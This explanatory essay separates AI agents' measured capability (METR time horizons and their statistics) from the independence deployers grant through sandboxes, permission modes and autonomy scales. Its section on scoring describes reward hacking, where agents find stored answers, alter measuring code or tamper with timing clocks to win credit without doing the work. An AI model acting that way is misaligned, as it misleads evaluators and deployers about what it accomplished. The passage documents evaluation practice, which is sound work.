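# Capability horizons and the independence given to AI agents

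## Why are an agent's ability and its independence two different things?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot can give advice about a faulty program, but an agent built on the same model can also open the program's files, change a line, run the program to check whether the fault is gone, and try again if it is not.

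A tool is a function that the model can call. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes tools as the means by which an agent pulls information from an outside source or pushes information to it. Tools let an agent search the web, send an email or run a command on a computer, for example. Software called the harness carries out the action the model has chosen, returns the result, and lets the model choose again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, divides this loop into three steps: gather context, take action, observe the outcome. Nobody has to type anything between turns of the loop, so whether it pauses for a person depends on how someone has configured the system.

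Researchers and companies do not agree on a definition of "agent", as Lassiter and Bent document. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf. Anthropic has emphasised that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models as agents, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. This simpler definition is more useful here because OpenAI's makes independence part of the definition. Under OpenAI's wording, a system that must ask before every step is barely an agent, and one could not sensibly ask how much independence it should have.

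### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is a test environment intended to be isolated from real systems, so that errors have no outside effect. If an agent deletes a database inside a sandbox, the testers replace it with a new copy.

A permission is a technical or organisational rule that lets an agent take a kind of action, with or without approval. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, sets these rules. A deployer might let an agent read every file in a project, require it to ask before changing one, and bar it from the payroll system.

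Sellers of coding agents use "sandbox" in a slightly different way, which can mislead. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes the sandbox as a technical boundary around the commands the agent runs on a user's own computer. The sandbox determines which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before going further. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, where the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before an action and the sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs.

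Such a boundary limits damage, but the files inside it are usually the user's real files, unlike the stand-in files in a test sandbox. An agent can stay within the boundary and still do harm, for example by overwriting a week of unsaved work.

### One agent in two jobs

Suppose researchers give a coding agent a programming task in a test sandbox, with complete instructions and the tools it needs. Skilled programmers took about four hours to do the same task. Nobody answers the agent's questions, approves its commands or corrects its mistakes, and at the end a script checks the program and marks it as correct.

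A company now installs the same agent, with the same model and tools, to work on its own software. The company can choose Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and a programmer has to read and approve each request. It can also choose auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead, or a mode that skips nearly all the checks. Codex offers a comparable range, from a read-only setting, in which the agent can look at files but needs approval to change them, to full access, with no boundary and no requests for approval.

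In a terminal, a Claude Code user can switch between the ordinary modes by pressing two keys. Switching changes how much the model does before a person sees its work, but not how well it programs.

The researchers could safely give the agent complete freedom in the test because the sandbox prevented harm, as a supervisor would elsewhere. That freedom was part of the test design, and nobody had concluded that the agent deserved it. Anthropic describes such evaluations as an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, and both differences from real use matter to a company that reads the result.

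Ability and independence are not perfectly separate, because rules about oversight affect what an agent gets done. An agent in read-only mode cannot finish a programming task however skilled it is, and an agent that gets an answer to a well-placed question may succeed at a task it would have failed alone. But these rules are external to the agent, and a deployer can change them in a moment, whereas changing an agent's ability usually requires a new model or better tools.

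### Three quantities that share a vocabulary of hours

Much of the confusion arises because people describe agents in hours, and the hours can refer to different things.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which a statistical model of the agent's test results predicts success at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known estimates are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and compares those times with the agents' successes and failures. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should succeed on about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A single success on one such task, as in the example above, is much weaker evidence of ability than a measured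 horizon.

Run time is the clock time an agent works before it stops. It may stop because it has finished, because it has a question, or because a person has interrupted it.

An agent's independence is how far it acts in a given deployment without human direction, approval or review. It has no natural unit. Published scales of "autonomy levels" divide it into steps, mostly by the role left to the human, but one can also describe it by listing the checks the deployer has removed.

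A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about four hours. METR explains on its website that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial, and they need to look up less. An agent might finish a four-hour task in well under an hour.

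An agent's capability horizon and its run time can move in opposite directions. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may do the same work faster, so its run time falls as its ability rises. Run time can also grow with no gain in ability. METR gives the example of a list of a thousand mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. The list is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could easily split it between them. An agent might spend days on the list, but finishing it would be evidence of a horizon of about an hour.

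Neither the length of the tasks an agent can complete nor the time it spends running determines how much oversight it gets. One agent may run all night while a second system checks each of its actions and a person reads the results before anything takes effect. Another may run for thirty seconds and send a payment that nobody looks at until the bank statement arrives. The agent that sent the payment has more independence, despite its much shorter run.

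Research papers add to the confusion by using "autonomy" for both independence and ability. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention, so an agent with low autonomy often pauses for approval. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools people build for agents, similarly distinguishes the actions that tools make available to an agent from its autonomy, which depends on how the system is configured. But *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete end to end above a chosen success rate, which is a measure of ability closely related to the time horizon.

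Both uses of "autonomy" are defensible within their own papers, but readers can go wrong when they carry a result from one to the other. A manager who learns that a new agent has "reached a higher level of autonomy" could take this as news about its skill or as advice to stop checking its work. "Independence" is the safer word for what a deployer grants.

### The employee who still needs a signature

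Workplaces have long treated ability and authority as separate. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this as their model for agents in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil. They write that a person may be fully capable of doing a task alone and still have to seek approval first, or may have authority to act only within a limited scope.

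A firm may require a second signature on large payments even when the clerk who prepares them has made no mistakes for years. The rule exists because a colleague may notice a wrong account number, money sent to the wrong place is hard to get back, and the sum is large, not because anyone doubts the clerk's ability. The same firm may let the clerk or a trainee buy stationery without asking anyone. Authority can therefore fall short of ability, or exceed it when the stakes are small enough. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that a highly capable agent may work under tight limits, while a less capable one may have more freedom within a narrow scope.

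One company built an agent system to help engineers who review reports from oil and gas fields. The system can plan an analysis and call tools to carry it out, but the company lets it only advise. Engineers make every consequential decision, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues still treat ability as an upper limit on independence. An assessment of what a system can do rules out some levels of independence, and the choice among the rest then depends on risk. This seems right as far as it goes, because there is no reason to leave an agent alone with work it cannot do unless its failures are harmless.

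The comparison with employees is imperfect, mostly in ways that call for more caution with agents. Employees generally earn independence by working under people who see their mistakes, whereas an agent's horizon comes from a test in which mistakes do no harm. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor, with little or no prior context, could do in two hours. An agent with a long horizon is therefore like a very able newcomer, and a firm does not normally give a newcomer control of its bank account because of a good test result. One employee can also make only so many mistakes in a day, but a deployer can run many copies of an agent, all prone to the same error. Finally, employees are personally accountable for misconduct, while responsibility for an agent stays with the organisation. Zheng and colleagues would therefore limit an agent's freedom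 to the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept.

In one respect, though, agents are easier to judge than people. Testers can put the same agent through the same task many times, and a deployer can record every command it runs. The evidence needed to justify trusting an agent may therefore be easier to get than the evidence employers usually have about their staff, but someone has to collect it.

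### Why the distinction presses in late 2026

When agents did short jobs, deployers could ignore the question of how much independence to give them, because approving a handful of commands takes a programmer only a minute or two. Longer jobs require more approvals. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that a user cannot start a large task and walk away if every file change and command needs approval.

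Anthropic has since made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, as it announced in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to its current documentation, the default also covers interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Anthropic presents the change partly as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, and cites one customer, Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

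Deployers also run several agents at once. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes arrangements in which each agent has its own working copy of a project. In the most autonomous arrangements, a coordinating program gives agents work from a queue, and a person steps in only when something fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception", and it depends on someone noticing the failures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI's agents take on research tasks that would take a person several hours, but they still often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct.

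In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Deployers may still be tempted to treat a longer horizon as a reason to remove oversight. Agents can attempt longer tasks while people have no more attention to give than before, and an agent that succeeds more often should need fewer corrections.

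The company in the example has learned from the test that its agent can probably write the program, but the horizon is not enough by itself to decide whether to stop approving the agent's commands. The company also needs to know how likely its staff or systems are to notice a wrong command before the damage is done, how completely they could reverse the effects, and how much it would lose if they could neither catch the mistake nor undo it.

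## How is a capability horizon measured, and what does the number say?

The horizon that the company read about comes from a procedure METR published in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time as its scale, so that readers can compare very weak and very strong models and the results still mean something outside the test. Turning people's times and agents' results into a single number requires several choices, and some of them change that number by more than the gap between one generation of models and the next.

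### Tasks that a program can mark

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were fragments of software work that take a person less than a minute, such as picking out the one shell script among four files. Seven were machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. Most of the rest were software tasks that take between one minute and around 30 hours. In one, which takes a person about nine minutes, the agent finds and fixes a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In another, which takes just under an hour, it writes a script to convert data from one format to another, using examples to work out how. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

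Each task has written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. If a task allows partial scores, the testers set a pass threshold by hand. Kwa and colleagues also made sure that each task had been completed by at least one person using the instructions provided. The tasks are self-contained, so a competent outsider needs no knowledge of a particular project or its history.

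### Where the human times come from

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow finishers less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In its note on limitations, METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

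METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Still, when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

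On the other hand, METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need in their own job, because the hired professionals start each task without prior context. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair METR's own software as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a 16-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who already knows the project one to three hours.

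The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

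### Six runs and a curve

To test a model, METR connects it to a harness and tries it on a small, separate set of tasks. Staff use these trials to choose the harness and remove failures unrelated to ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main suite six times, independently, within limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. This gives a success rate for each task.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted probability of success is

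p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)^β)

Here h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half at t = h₅₀. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it treats going from one minute to two as the same step as going from one hour to two. This scale is useful for a task suite whose longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest.

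To find the horizon at any other success rate q, one solves the same formula for t:

h(q) = h₅₀ × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

For q = 80%, the fraction is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h₅₀ divided by 4^(1/β). It depends only on h₅₀ and β, the two numbers that describe the whole curve.

METR acknowledges an odd consequence of this. If an agent gets better at very long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length. The agent's 80% horizon can therefore shrink even though it has become no worse at easy tasks. In its note, METR recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who has enough tasks to fit one, and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

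*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits such a curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Over most of the range, tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily as the time they take humans increases, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart.

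### The published values

The table gives selected 50% horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The first four rows come from METR's January release, before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra, a member of METR's staff, wrote two days after the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
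| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

To obtain the intervals, METR repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own results, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same sort. It does not include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, which ErnestScribbler calculates would widen it by another 14%.

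For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the range is more than twelve times the lower end. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few tasks were left to show where its ability stops. For the same reason, Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

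METR's next large update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite contains more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Horizons from different suites are not directly comparable. When METR changed suites in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

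Some horizon figures for newer models are converted from other scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many tests, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models have a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. These conversions assume that the earlier relation between index and horizon still holds beyond the point where METR stopped trusting its own measurements.

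Estimates of how fast horizons grow are much more reliable than estimates of any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%. One of the paper's main authors, who wrote METR's note on limitations, says that the slope of the long-run trend was among the most important things to estimate, and the exact horizon of any particular model was not. The trend can be enough for a forecaster, but a deployer is deciding about one model and needs to know that model's horizon.

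### Half the tasks, or half the time?

A 50% success rate on four-hour tasks could mean that an agent can do half of such tasks dependably and the other half not at all. It could also mean that every four-hour task is a coin toss. According to METR, the truth lies in between. Its example is GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. (METR gives the horizon in this example as around 2 hours 17 minutes, the older figure from before the suite changed.)

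Trying again therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, five attempts at a task would nearly always include a success. On a task from the third that GPT-5 always failed, five attempts would most likely all fail. A deployer cannot tell which group its own job belongs to from the horizon or from the job's length, because all three groups contain tasks of about the same length.

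"Every time" should also be read with caution when it is based on only six runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs slightly more than half the time. Six passes are therefore good evidence that the agent can do the task, but weak evidence that it will do so reliably.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

Agents can fool an automatic scorer and get credit without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent might find the stored answer or change the code that measures the result. An agent that has to make a program faster might instead tamper with the clock that times it. METR searches the runs for signs of reward hacking with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to re-score them.

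How cheated runs are scored makes little difference for most models, but it decided the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours under one treatment of the cheating and more than 270 hours under another. The horizon falls if cheated runs count as failures and rises if they count as successes. Either choice has an outsized effect near the top of the suite, because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve. If a handful of them switch from failure to success, the curve may not fall to 50% anywhere in the range of the data, and the horizon is then the point where the extrapolated curve crosses 50%. The longest tasks in the original suite took about 30 hours, so 270 hours is almost certainly far beyond anything the agent attempted.

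The lower figure is more sensible for a buyer, since cheating does not get a program written. But it counts both honest failures and false passes as failures, so it doesn't show a deployer how often an agent produces each. The difference matters because false passes are much harder to spot in real use.

### From 50% to 99%

Few companies would let an agent work unchecked on tasks it fails half the time, or one time in five. They might want to use the curve to find the task length at which the agent would succeed 99% of the time. The formula gives this length directly, but the result needs careful interpretation.

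Take a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the edge of what METR considers reliable on the 1.1 suite. For the 80% horizon, Naam reads 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart. The ratio between the two fixes the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(h₅₀ / h₈₀) = ln 4 / ln 4 = 1

With a slope of 1, the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. The odds are 2 to 1 for an eight-hour task and 16 to 1, or about 94%, for a one-hour task. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is 16 hours divided by 99, a little under ten minutes.

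The 99% horizon depends heavily on the 80% figure. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which here would make the 80% horizon 3.2 hours instead of 4. The 99% horizon would then be less than five minutes, and with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours it would be about four minutes. A change of less than an hour in the 80% horizon, far inside METR's margins of error, more than halves the 99% horizon.

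The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a different curve, based on the idea of a half-life. On this model an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in every minute's worth of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The probability of success is then

p(t) = 2^(−t / h₅₀)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks, and its success rate halves again with each additional 16 hours. It succeeds on 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes.

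| Success rate | Logistic curve, 80% horizon of 4 hours | Logistic curve, 80% horizon of 3.2 hours | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 31 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

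All three columns reduce a horizon of two working days to a few minutes. This is a useful warning, but the exact figures are unreliable. The half-life model is already inaccurate at an 80% success rate, where it makes the horizon about three times shorter than at 50%, while METR's data show a factor of four or five. Its assumption that failures occur at random as the work goes on also fits poorly with the GPT-5 example. If they did, most tasks of a given length would show a mixture of passes and failures, but two thirds of them did not. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in horizons to agents getting better at this.

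The logistic curve has a different weakness. Its two parameters are fitted to results from tasks of all lengths, so it may not be accurate for the shortest ones. Fithian's finding matters here because all the estimates of the 99% horizon fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where the length of a task has almost no effect on its difficulty for AI. If an agent succeeded on 99.2% of tasks throughout that range, its 99% horizon would be more than 30 minutes, but with four more failures per thousand tasks, a success rate of 98.8%, it would be less than two minutes.

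METR estimates that measuring the 99% figure directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, whereas the 1.1 suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. An agent that fails one task in a hundred would still complete 300 different tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 300 is roughly the minimum needed to justify a claim of 99% reliability. The test has to use varied tasks rather than repeated runs of the same one, because a set of similar problems may not include the kind that the agent fails in use.

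The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If the scoring program rejects correct work on 2% of them, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones, but even if they do, their current lengths would still have to be measured.

### What the test leaves out

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work, first in their subject matter. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons over all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. When its researchers applied the method to other fields, they found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio,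 a 16-hour horizon in programming would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes on these tasks. Task length may also not be the right measure in every field. OpenAI found that on a set of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, had no relation to a model's success rate.

The test tasks leave out prior context by design, as the repairs to METR's own software showed. An employee knows why a strange line of code exists and which customer depends on it. The tasks don't require this knowledge, so an agent that would have broken something without it loses no marks.

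The tasks also don't involve conversations with a person over several turns, or coordinating or competing with other agents. This matters more as horizons lengthen, because most projects that take people months are collaborations. METR asks in its note what a three-year horizon would mean. It might describe an agent that could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that needed no manager at all, and the tasks in the suite can't show which.

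The tasks have clear goals because a program has to be able to mark the results. Automatic scoring also favours AI models because developers train them extensively on problems with checkable answers, so the tasks resemble their training. The November update tries to cover work that can't be scored this way. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Real jobs mix both kinds of work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents on its own research tasks of two to four hours.

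The benchmark's tasks mostly don't involve live systems. Drawing on a list in METR's own paper, Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks require the agent to conserve a limited resource and very few penalize mistakes. In a company, a wrong command may use up the month's computing budget or take down a service while customers are using it. Witkin considers the benchmark close to uninformative, which goes too far, because it clearly separates GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes, from Opus 4.6, with one of many hours. But the point about mistakes is correct, and it is the most important one for deciding how much independence to give an agent.

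The horizon is calculated from passes and failures, and every failure has the same weight. An agent would score zero whether it stopped after ten minutes and reported that it was stuck, confidently submitted a wrong program, or wiped the disk before giving a wrong answer. An agent that deleted something it should have kept would still pass if the scorer accepted its output file. Two agents with the same 16-hour horizon could therefore differ greatly in how much damage they do when they fail.

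## What do autonomy levels and permission settings describe?

Researchers measure a time horizon by having an agent work alone in a sandbox, so the result doesn't help a deployer decide how closely to watch the agent elsewhere. Researchers and companies use another number, the autonomy level, for that. Most autonomy scales have five or six steps, from a person doing nearly everything to the agent working unattended. On most of these scales, a label such as "Level 4" describes an arrangement between an agent and the people around it, not a grade the agent has earned.

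Such scales are older than language models. Zheng and colleagues cite a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on how people and computers control undersea machines. The car industry's scale, probably the best known, runs from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, treats it as a model because drivers, insurers and regulators all know what the driver must do at each level. At Level 2, for instance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thinks agents lack any such shared vocabulary. He estimates that most organisations using agents decide case by case how much freedom to allow.

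### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its example, a user asks an agent for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. The agent, its tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

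At Level 1, the user acts as an operator and runs the project. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine and looks for related papers when the user highlights an idea. It carries out a task only when the user asks for it or accepts a suggestion.

When the user is a collaborator (Level 2), the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The user might assign the reading to the agent and do the data analysis themselves. Both write in a shared document, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

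At Level 3, the agent leads and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them. The user can comment, pause the work or ask the agent to repeat a step, but may be unable to take over or edit the results directly.

An approver (Level 4) hears from the agent only when the agent cannot continue, for example because it needs a password, or when it reaches an action that requires a signature. The user can list those actions beforehand. Before writing the report, the agent proposes a format and asks for a yes or no, whereas the Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

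An observer (Level 5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Each role describes both how often the agent needs the user and how much the user can do, but in practice these can vary separately. In Osmani's account of ordinary work with coding agents, the programmer hands over a bounded task, stays nearby and rarely gets involved, but can interrupt. This programmer is like an approver because the agent seldom needs help, and like a collaborator because the programmer can step in. A deployer who knows only the level may therefore not know whether anyone could stop a mistake in progress.

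Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If a coordinating agent gives work to a second agent and discusses it at every step, the coordinating agent counts as a collaborator, though no person may have seen any of the exchange. To judge how independent the second agent is from human oversight, someone would have to trace the chain of requests back to a person.

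Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unattended all day has high autonomy and low agency.

Feng and colleagues' example shows that developers can build the same agent at any of the five levels, but not that all five would be sensible. They accept this, and think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound when nobody steps in. They suggest exceptions for closed environments, such as a sandbox, and for work so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse. An agent's ability clearly matters to the second exception, so capability affects which levels are worth considering, even though it does not determine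 the level.

### Separate scales for permission and capability

Zheng and colleagues, the ExxonMobil group, say that Feng and colleagues describe human roles clearly but give no method for assessing what an agent can do or for weighing the consequences of a given level. Zheng's group uses two scales. The Allowed Autonomy Level is what the organisation permits, and the Autonomous Capability Level is what the system could do without restrictions.

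| Step | Allowed Autonomy Level | Autonomous Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, "hands on": a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time | C1: recognises patterns and returns a result when called |
| 2 | A2, "instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out every action | C2: reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way back or other safeguards | C3: plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define |
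| 4 | A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve individual steps | C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent decides within them | C5: runs whole operations, monitors itself and adapts |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow: A1 for a C1 system, A2 for C2, and so on up to A5. They then consider the possible harm, whether the actions are reversible, who is accountable and what safeguards exist, and choose a level at or below that maximum. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and in one case they judged that a C4 system could run at A2 or A3.

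The remark that a less capable agent may have more freedom within a narrow scope is consistent with the cap if it means more freedom than certain more capable agents have. For example, a C3 agent at A3 has more freedom than a C4 agent that the company holds at A2, and neither exceeds its cap.

The cap fails, however, for simple systems that act alone. An email filter that moves spam to a junk folder recognises patterns but does no planning, so it is a C1 system. Its cap is A1, where a person calls the agent for each task and corrects any error directly. In practice, the filter handles every message without anyone calling it, and most owners check the junk folder only when something is missing. Few people would object, because the filter can do only one small thing and its owner can usually undo it.

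The cap would still be low if reviewers rated the whole email program instead of the filter alone, because a program that sorts messages by a fixed rule does no planning either. Zheng and colleagues recommend rating the whole system, since several C3 agents can together behave like a C4 one.

Each A level sets both the human's role and the breadth of the work. A1 covers a single local task with a person in charge, and A5 covers the whole organisation with nobody supervising decisions. No level describes an unsupervised agent doing a single local task, such as Feng and colleagues' calculator agent. Capping an agent's A level by its general capability makes sense for breadth, because a system that cannot plan should not run a department. But to decide how much supervision an agent needs, reviewers have to know whether it can do the particular job reliably, and its general capability level is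 a poor guide to that.

The cap has a different weakness for strong agents, which it hardly restricts. Zheng and colleagues already place some of the most advanced coding tools at C4, so the cap rules out only A5 for them. They left benchmarks out of the definitions because levels tied to particular test scores would soon go out of date. As a result, a coding agent's horizon could grow from five hours to fifteen without changing its C level or its cap, and the choice of autonomy level would depend entirely on the judgement about risk in the second step.

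### From levels to settings

Autonomy levels have an effect only when software enforces them. Reavis points out that a policy allowing an agent to change only development systems is meaningless if the agent has access to live ones and nothing stops it from using them. His scale, from 0 to 5, is mostly a list of enforcement mechanisms, most of which coding products already offer as settings.

Under the strictest arrangement that still lets an agent act, a person approves every action, much as in Claude Code's Manual mode. The software holds each proposed action until someone accepts, changes or rejects it. Osmani calls this the default for most people and warns of approval fatigue, in which every request comes to feel the same regardless of what it would do.

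A person can approve a plan once instead of approving each change. In Reavis's example, an agent restructuring a codebase makes dozens of changes after one approval. The software then has to keep the agent within the plan and let people pause it, and it becomes more important to have a saved copy to return to.

When approval is by class of action, people set rules instead of deciding on each action. Reavis describes limits by type (the agent may modify configuration files but not delete them), by scope (development systems but not live ones) and by value (expenses up to $1,000). Software checks each action against the rules, then lets it run, blocks and records it, or sends it to a person. In coding products, the rules are often lists of permitted commands and of folders where the agent may write. Good rules save people from reading hundreds of harmless requests, but a badly written rule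 lets the agent repeat the same mistake without review.

Automatic approval, as in Claude Code's auto mode, uses a second AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, for actions at the edge of the permitted area. The reviewing model does not get tired, but it may miss the same problems as the first model.

Running an agent in the background changes when a person checks its work without changing its permissions, so an agent could work all night with permission only to read files. In Codex's Goal mode, the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews in a cycle until it meets a set condition. Claude Code has commands for repeated and scheduled work. Osmani advises using such modes only when software can check the stopping condition, such as whether a web page responds within one second. A general aim like improving the user experience does not qualify.

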